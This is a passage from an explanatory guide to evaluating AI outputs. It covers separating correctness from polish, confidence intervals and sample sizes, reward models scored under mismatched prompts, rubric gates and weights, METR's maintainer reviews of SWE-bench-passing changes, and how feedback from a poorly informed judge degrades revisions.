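|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Wrong | 3.9 | 3.1 |

correctness = ((8.8 − 3.9) + (7.6 − 3.1)) / 2 = 4.7

polish = ((8.8 − 7.6) + (3.9 − 3.1)) / 2 = 1.0

Correctness now affects the score nearly five times as much as polish, and a pass mark of 7 separates correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the change comes from the wrong answers, which lost 4.0 points if polished and 3.1 if plain, while the correct ones gained less than a point. The grader evidently had the ability to check the answers all along but lacked the information it needed.

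It gives an extra point for good prose, so it still isn't a pure verifier. That would matter when comparing two equally accurate systems that differ in style.

The 0.7-point gap between correct and wrong answers when the evaluator can't see the task also needs an explanation, since a task-blind evaluator can't detect an error that depends on the task. Some of the wrong answers may contain mistakes that are visible without it, such as bad arithmetic. The designer can check the items one by one to see whether a few of them produce the gap. If the gap remains without those items, the wrong answers may differ in some other visible way, such as being shorter.

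These numbers also depend on how large the edits were. If the plain answers had been nearly unreadable, polishing them would have raised scores more. The 4.7-point effect of correctness is specific to this grader and these answers, so the designer should use the kind of errors and the range of prose that the grader will see in practice.

### Intervals and sample size

The averages above would be convincing from 200 tasks and nearly worthless from five. To add an interval, calculate the effect of correctness separately for each task from its four answers. Then take the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* of those effects. With *n* tasks, an approximate 95% interval is:

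m ± 1.96 × s / √n

Suppose the effect without the task has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.5 across 36 tasks. The interval is 0.7 ± 0.49, from 0.21 to 1.19. The grader probably responds a little to correctness, but the top of the interval is nearly six times the bottom, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The sample size *n* is the number of tasks. Four answers to each of 36 tasks give 144 scores, but the scores aren't independent, because an unusual task affects all four of its answers. Averaging several scores for each answer reduces random variation, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative.

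A complicated measure, such as the quality of the best 30% of responses, may have no simple formula for its uncertainty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and keep each prompt's responses together. They redo the whole calculation on the new sample, repeat both steps many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

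To choose a sample size, run a pilot on perhaps 20 tasks to estimate *s*, and decide how wide an interval would still be useful. For an interval of ± *h*:

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5, an interval of ± 0.25 needs 139 tasks, nearly four times the 36 above. If the aim is only to detect an effect of size *d*, replacing 1.96 with 2.8 and *h* with *d* gives the number of tasks for which the interval will exclude zero about 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.7 takes 36 tasks.

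A pass/fail grader needs more tasks. In the worst case, the interval around a pass rate is about ±10 percentage points with 100 tasks and ±5 with 400. Thakur and colleagues used 400 questions and found by bootstrapping that their main result varied little at that size.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that an effect is absent. To claim that a grader ignores polish, the designer should decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Running all five tests also makes a false positive more likely. If a grader responded to none of the changes and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Using 99% intervals, with 2.58 in place of 1.96, reduces that to about 5%.

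### Scoring responses under the wrong prompt

In a side analysis in *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran two of the five tests, and several variations, on a much larger scale. They took responses to the 519 prompts in the validation set of HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, and scored each response under its own prompt, under "donor" prompts taken from other items, and under one generic instruction used for every response.

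Replacing each response's prompt with a random one lowered scores on all six main reward models, by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores. When each response was scored under its own prompt and four random ones, its own prompt gave the highest score for between 88% and 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance.

To compare the influences on the score, they fitted a statistical model to all the combinations. In outline:

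score = response effect + prompt effect + match effect (own prompt only) + remainder

The response effect measures how well a response scores across prompts, and the prompt effect measures how much a prompt raises the score of any response paired with it. The match effect is the extra score a response gets when paired with its own prompt. It was the largest term, at 4 to 18 times the response effect, so these reward models' scores depended far more on whether a response belonged to its prompt than on which response it was.

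To test whether the original prompt would raise the score of any reply, the researchers replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then scored higher than all four random prompts only 19% to 21% of the time, about the 20% expected by chance, so the effect depended on the response as well as the prompt. The reward models also weren't reacting to every change of wording, since paraphrasing the prompts accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores.

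A large match effect still isn't evidence of verification, because a random donor prompt is usually about another subject. The reward models' scores fell much less when the substituted question covered part of the original one, by an average of 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 1.30 to 3.83 for random prompts on the same items. The response scored higher under its own question than under the partial one in only 69% to 79% of cases. But a full answer may be a decent answer to part of the question, so a small fall isn't necessarily a mistake. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't design any of these substitutions to make a correct response wrong, so their results can't replace the test of changing one decisive detail.

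Small technical errors can also distort this kind of test. Five of the six reward models are designed for text that ends with a marker. When the researchers left the marker out, the penalty for a wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations on four of them. A designer who made that mistake might conclude that the prompt hardly affects a reward model's score.

These findings don't conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose reward models' scores barely changed when the question was missing but changed more when it was replaced with a wrong one. A missing question is probably easier to infer from a mathematical solution than from most chat responses, because solutions tend to repeat the question's numbers.

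Reward models also differ a great deal from one another, so a published result on one may not hold for another. The smallest penalty for a wrong prompt was 1.09, for Tulu 3, and the largest was 3.65, for ArmoRM. The models differed as much when the generic instruction replaced the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the scores of each prompt's responses under the generic instruction and correlated these averages with those under the original prompts. The correlation was 0.81 for Tulu 3, whose averages changed fairly little, but only 0.13 for one of the Skywork models.

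### Recovering the task from the response

How much a grader can infer about a missing task depends on how much the response reveals. Lu and colleagues built a "prompt decoder" that tries to recover the task from the response alone. It predicts the vector, or list of numbers, that a language model uses internally to represent the prompt, rather than the prompt's wording.

The decoder first turns the response into a set of features, *u*, which describe its content. It then applies a formula with learned values *L* and *b* to predict the prompt's vector, *x*. The score is the squared distance between the prediction and the real vector:

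error = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

A low error means that the prompt is easy to infer from the response. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on about 20,000 prompts, each with four responses in different styles, so the decoder should learn to use what the responses share and ignore their style.

Two tests of the decoder used 300 pairs of responses, each made up of one that people preferred and one they rejected. In the first test, a language model rewrote the preferred response to be longer or more flattering, and the decoder had to give the original a lower error than the rewrite. In the second, it had to give the preferred response a lower error than the rejected one.

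| Subject | Picked the original over the rewrite | Picked the preferred response over the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 86% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 47% |
| Safety | 84% | 46% |
| All | 87.7% | 48.7% |

The decoder was good at detecting padding and flattery but no better than chance at identifying the better response. Lu and colleagues welcome the second result because it suggests that the decoder adds information that human preferences don't already supply. The result also shows that an answer can make its task easy to identify and still be wrong. The £30 and £24 answers are both obviously about the price of ten pens with a possible discount, so the decoder would probably give them similar errors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward responses that are on topic but false.

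When the decoder's error was added as an extra training signal, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the larger of two reward models and from 72.5% to 74.5% for the smaller. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. Both models became less accurate on safety questions, probably because a good refusal contains little about the harmful request and so looks off topic.

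They also tested whether the larger model preferred a lengthened response that stayed on topic to another long version that drifted slightly off topic. The reward model trained without the extra signal preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time, which is chance, and the one trained with it did so 64.2% of the time. An ordinary reward model may therefore fail to detect a slight mismatch even if it reacts strongly to a completely unrelated prompt.

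A designer can get some of the same information without training a decoder by giving a language model the output without the task, asking it to guess the question, and comparing the guess with the real one. If the guess includes every condition that matters, removing the task is a weak test of the grader, because the grader could make the same guess. For the £24 answer, the guess would probably include a discount on orders of ten or more, whereas the real task says "more than ten". A detail the model gets wrong like this is a good choice for the one detail to change.

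## Using both roles in one pipeline

A grader that rewards both correctness and polish combines verification with quality grading, usually without anyone having decided how much each should count. If the verifier and the quality grader are separate steps, the designer can decide how to combine them. The safest choices are to verify first and grade only what passes, or to run both steps on everything and report two scores.

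### How polish can pay for a wrong answer

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 of the pen shop's pricing questions. A verifier checks every price, and a quality grader scores every explanation out of ten. The numbers are invented, and each assistant explains its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right prices | 90 | 70 |
| Mean quality of the explanations | 5 | 8 |
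| Average of correctness and quality, out of ten | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Average if wrong answers score 0 and right ones score their quality | 4.5 | 5.6 |

To get the third row, the designer converts the share of right prices to a ten-point scale, so assistant A scores (9 + 5) / 2 = 7. Assistant B scores higher even though it quotes three times as many wrong prices.

A single answer can benefit in the same way, as the £24 answer did under the pens rubric. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example with equally weighted criteria, where a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that names Paris, because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing.

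In the last row of the table, the designer verifies first, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well written it is. Assistant B still wins when the designer averages over all 100 questions, because the polish on its right answers makes up for its extra wrong ones. Verifying first therefore prevents polish from raising the score of a wrong answer, but polish can still put the less accurate assistant ahead. If the designer instead reports accuracy and quality separately, as "90% right, quality 5" for A and "70% right, quality 8" for B, a shop that has to honour the prices it quotes can see that it should choose A.

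If the quality figure covers only the answers that passed, it can be misleading, because Assistant B's 70 right answers may be to easier questions, which are also easier to explain well. A fairer comparison uses only the two assistants' explanations on questions that both got right.

### Gates, caps and weights

A designer who needs a single number can still limit how much polish counts. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, combine three kinds of rule:

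- A gate is a condition that the work must meet to score anything, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.
- A blocker is an essential property. Work that lacks it can't score above a cap, for example 0.60.
- Weighted criteria give partial credit for the rest.

The weights *w* add up to 1, and each criterion has a score *c* between 0 and 1. In outline:

total = Σ w × c

score = 0 if any gate fails; the smaller of the total and the cap if a blocker fails; the total otherwise

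Partial credit preserves differences that a pass/fail score would hide. Four of the seven models in the benchmark earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Under the combined rule they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, with one clearly ahead of the other three.

A cap doesn't completely stop high quality from making up for a failed blocker. A change that would have scored 0.9 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.60 gets 0.60, which is still higher than the score of a change that passes every blocker and gets 0.5. If the work is unusable without a property, that property should be a gate.

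*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, scores each response on the weighted share of requirements it meets and on whether it meets all of them. Both scores become zero if the response fails a gate, which checks for an error that no amount of correct detail can offset, such as recommending lilies that are toxic to cats. The benchmark doesn't use gates everywhere, because a gate gives the same zero to a response with one fault and a response with twenty.

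Another option is to grade quality but leave that grade out of the final score. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), AI agents write tests for existing software. One check runs each agent's tests on working code and then on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. To pass, an agent must satisfy this check, submit an accurate list of its tests and cover the gaps named in the rubric. A judge also assesses where the agent put the tests and whether they follow the project's conventions, but those verdicts don't affect the final score.

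False alarms do more harm when verification comes first, because work that the verifier wrongly rejects never reaches the quality grader. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real software projects can be too strict, because they were written to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. In Yin and colleagues' study, the best model-written checkers rejected about a third of valid solutions. If such a checker screened work for the quality grader, the quality score would cover only solutions in a form that the checker happened to accept. Vrdoljak and colleagues guard against this by including alternative correct solutions in 35 of their tasks and confirming that the grader passes them. A designer can also have a person read a sample of the rejected outputs.

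A single weighted score is defensible when its users would accept the trade-offs its weights imply. *PanCanBench* (2026) scores answers to questions about pancreatic cancer by adding points for essential information, subtracting points for incorrect or contradictory statements, and dividing by the maximum. A weighted total is reasonable here because a long medical answer contains many statements and may have no single conclusion to verify. But helpful remarks should not offset a dangerous dose, so such an error needs a gate.

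Choosing the weights is difficult. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), five people rated how necessary each rubric criterion was, and the researchers compared those ratings with weights that experts had assigned. On 10 of the 48 rubrics they could compare, criteria with higher weights tended to have lower ratings. Changing the weights may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same, changed only how the verdicts were combined, and found no consistent improvement. The researchers conclude that the design of the criteria matters more.

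Leaderboards and training methods often need a single score anyway. In that case, the designer should publish the verification and quality scores alongside it so that readers can apply their own weights.

### METR's first comparison: 18 programming tasks

Two studies by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, give the best evidence that test results and overall acceptability can differ for the same work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

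METR then reviewed one change for each of 15 tasks by hand. It judged that all 15, including the four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before the project could merge them into its main code.

| Problem | Passed the tests (4 changes) | Failed the tests (11 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The core function was missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| The agent wrote too few tests | 4 | 10 |
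| Documentation was missing or poor | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

(The counts follow from METR's percentages. Two of the tasks needed no documentation.)

In one of the four changes that had passed, the agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It behaved the same as the human version on everything that mattered, but it was longer, didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average was 26 minutes for the four changes and 42 minutes for all 15.

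Four passing changes are too few to estimate how often passing work is unusable. Even if projects could merge half of such changes, all four in a sample this size would be unmergeable about one time in 16. The reviewers came from METR rather than the projects, and they evidently knew that an AI had written the changes, since METR's later study lists blinding to authorship as an improvement. They reviewed no human-written changes, so nobody knows how many of those they would have rejected.

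### Maintainers review changes that passed SWE-bench

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses most of these problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR hired four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 PRs that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

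The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted before the study, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that, even allowing for variation in maintainers' decisions, they would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

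METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the changes, but not that those were the original accepted changes. They could still have guessed who wrote a change, because the human changes are public and AI code often has a recognisable style. If they recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

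METR also told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, because they couldn't run the projects' usual checks on old versions of the code. This information is relevant to correctness, but it may have made them look for bugs less thoroughly. METR also asked them to ignore whether the author had written new tests, which favoured the AI changes.

The baseline is less certain than METR's intervals suggest. With 47 changes, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR left out of its calculations. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may just reflect a stricter reviewer.

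Part of the 24-point gap comes from errors that the tests missed. Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection, such as poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to fix the issue. A change that breaks other code is incorrect, and better tests might have caught it. The study therefore shows that passing SWE-bench's tests is weak evidence that a project can use a change, but the gap doesn't measure code quality alone.

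The gap also matters for forecasts. METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench covers too narrow a range of task lengths for either figure to be precise, but the difference is large.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

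A reviewer's acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 already merged changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the paper's criterion, while nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. A pipeline meant to produce fast code has to include speed measurements as well as a review.

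### When the system revises its work on the evaluator's report

An evaluator that only produces a score doesn't change the work when it is wrong. But if a system revises its work based on the errors an evaluator reports, a falsely reported error can lead the system to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in the repair-loop part of their study, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two small open models had written 1,080 responses to IFEval instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements. Each model then revised its own responses after receiving one of several kinds of feedback. The researchers checked the revisions with a program because a second judge might have made the same mistakes as the first and counted them as improvements.

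They ran similar tests on 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems:

| | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from a judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a bare instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
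| After error reports from a program with the answers | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following tasks, the judge without the material saw only the response. After revising with its feedback, the models met 90 requirements they had previously failed, but failed 331 they had previously met. When they were told to revise without any feedback, they corrected a similar number of failures, 98, but newly failed only 56 requirements. The models still had the original instruction when they revised, so they could find some of their mistakes without feedback.

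Of the 331 requirements that the models broke, the judge had wrongly complained about 185. For example, a judge that doesn't know the user asked for 300 words may call a 310-word response too long, and the model then cuts it to 250. The judge hadn't mentioned the other 146. The models broke those while changing something else, as when cutting a paragraph also removes a keyword that the instruction required.

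More rounds made the damage worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60%.

Showing the judge part of the task helped very little. In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the user's request but removed every requirement about format, length, keywords and similar constraints, as if an operator had put those in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave the same result.

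Revisions guided by the judge that saw the full instruction fixed 128 requirements and broke 64. That is much better, but it beat the bare instruction to revise by only about one percentage point, and the order reversed on the smaller subset. The program's list of faults did best because it named only requirements that the response had failed. Most responses had no such faults and stayed unchanged, and the revisions broke only 13 requirements.

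A score without an explanation was poor feedback. When the judge with the full instruction gave only a mark from 1 to 5, the share of requirements met rose by 3.6 points on the subset, compared with 5.9 points when the model was told only to revise. The model can learn from a low mark that something is wrong, but not what to change.

### Why a bare instruction to revise did most harm in arithmetic

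On the arithmetic problems, the bare instruction to revise did more harm than any other feedback. The model made 69 of the 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a response against its instruction by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult when it checks a finished calculation. Asking for a revision may then imply that the answer is wrong and push the model to change it.

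That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The number of revisions probably matters too, because the bare instruction applied to every solution, whereas a judge that found no fault triggered no revision. It would be fairer to compare revisions of the same solutions under both conditions.

Showing Gemini the arithmetic problem didn't make it a reliable judge. Its feedback fixed 23 solutions and broke 29, and only about a fifth of its complaints were correct. The answer key did help, even though it only showed the model which solutions were wrong.

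The researchers repeated the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Without the relevant material, its feedback again lowered results on all three sets, by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. The interval for arithmetic reached zero. With the material, its feedback raised results by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Both patterns held in two further runs. The harm from a judge without the material isn't limited to one model, but the benefit of showing the material depends on how well the judge uses it.

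The models that revised their work were small, and a stronger model might reject a false complaint, but it would be unwise to rely on that. The judge should see the task and identify the requirement or evidence behind each complaint. After every revision, including one meant only to improve the style, the pipeline should verify the whole output again and keep the earlier version if the new one is worse. In the pens example, a quality grader might ask for a shorter answer, and the writer might cut the sentence that explains why the discount doesn't apply.

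### A checklist for a published score

Anyone who publishes an evaluation score should state seven things with it:

- Role: whether the evaluator verifies, grades quality or does both, and how the score combines them.
- Inputs shown: everything the evaluator received, including any instructions from an operator and earlier messages.
- Inputs hidden: what the designers withheld or the pipeline left out, by name. "Blind" is not enough.
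- Comparison: the test, source, reference answer or standard against which the evaluator judged the output.
- Misses: the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator passed, and who decided that they were faulty.
- False alarms: the share of correct outputs that it rejected, with the same detail.
- Use of the verdict: whether people use it to rank systems, accept or reject single outputs, request revisions or train a model.

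The last item affects which errors matter. An error that shifts every score equally leaves a ranking unchanged but can change who passes. False alarms matter most when a system revises its work.

The checklist looks like this for the two evaluators in METR's second study:

| | SWE-bench tests | METR's maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Verification | Both, in one decision to accept or request changes |
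| Inputs shown | The change | The change, the issue, the project's code, and the fact that the change had passed the tests |
| Inputs hidden | The issue and the project's standards for code | The author, and results from the project's usual automatic checks |
| Comparison | The behaviour that the tests specify | Each maintainer's own standard for accepting code |
| Misses | Some, since maintainers found bugs in changes that had passed | Not measured |
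| False alarms | A valid change rejected on 1 of 27 issues, in a small sample that wasn't random | At most 32%, if every original human change deserved acceptance |
| Use of the verdict | Comparing models | Estimating how much passing work a project could use |

"Not measured" is a useful entry because it shows readers that a maintainer's approval in this study isn't known to mean that the code works.
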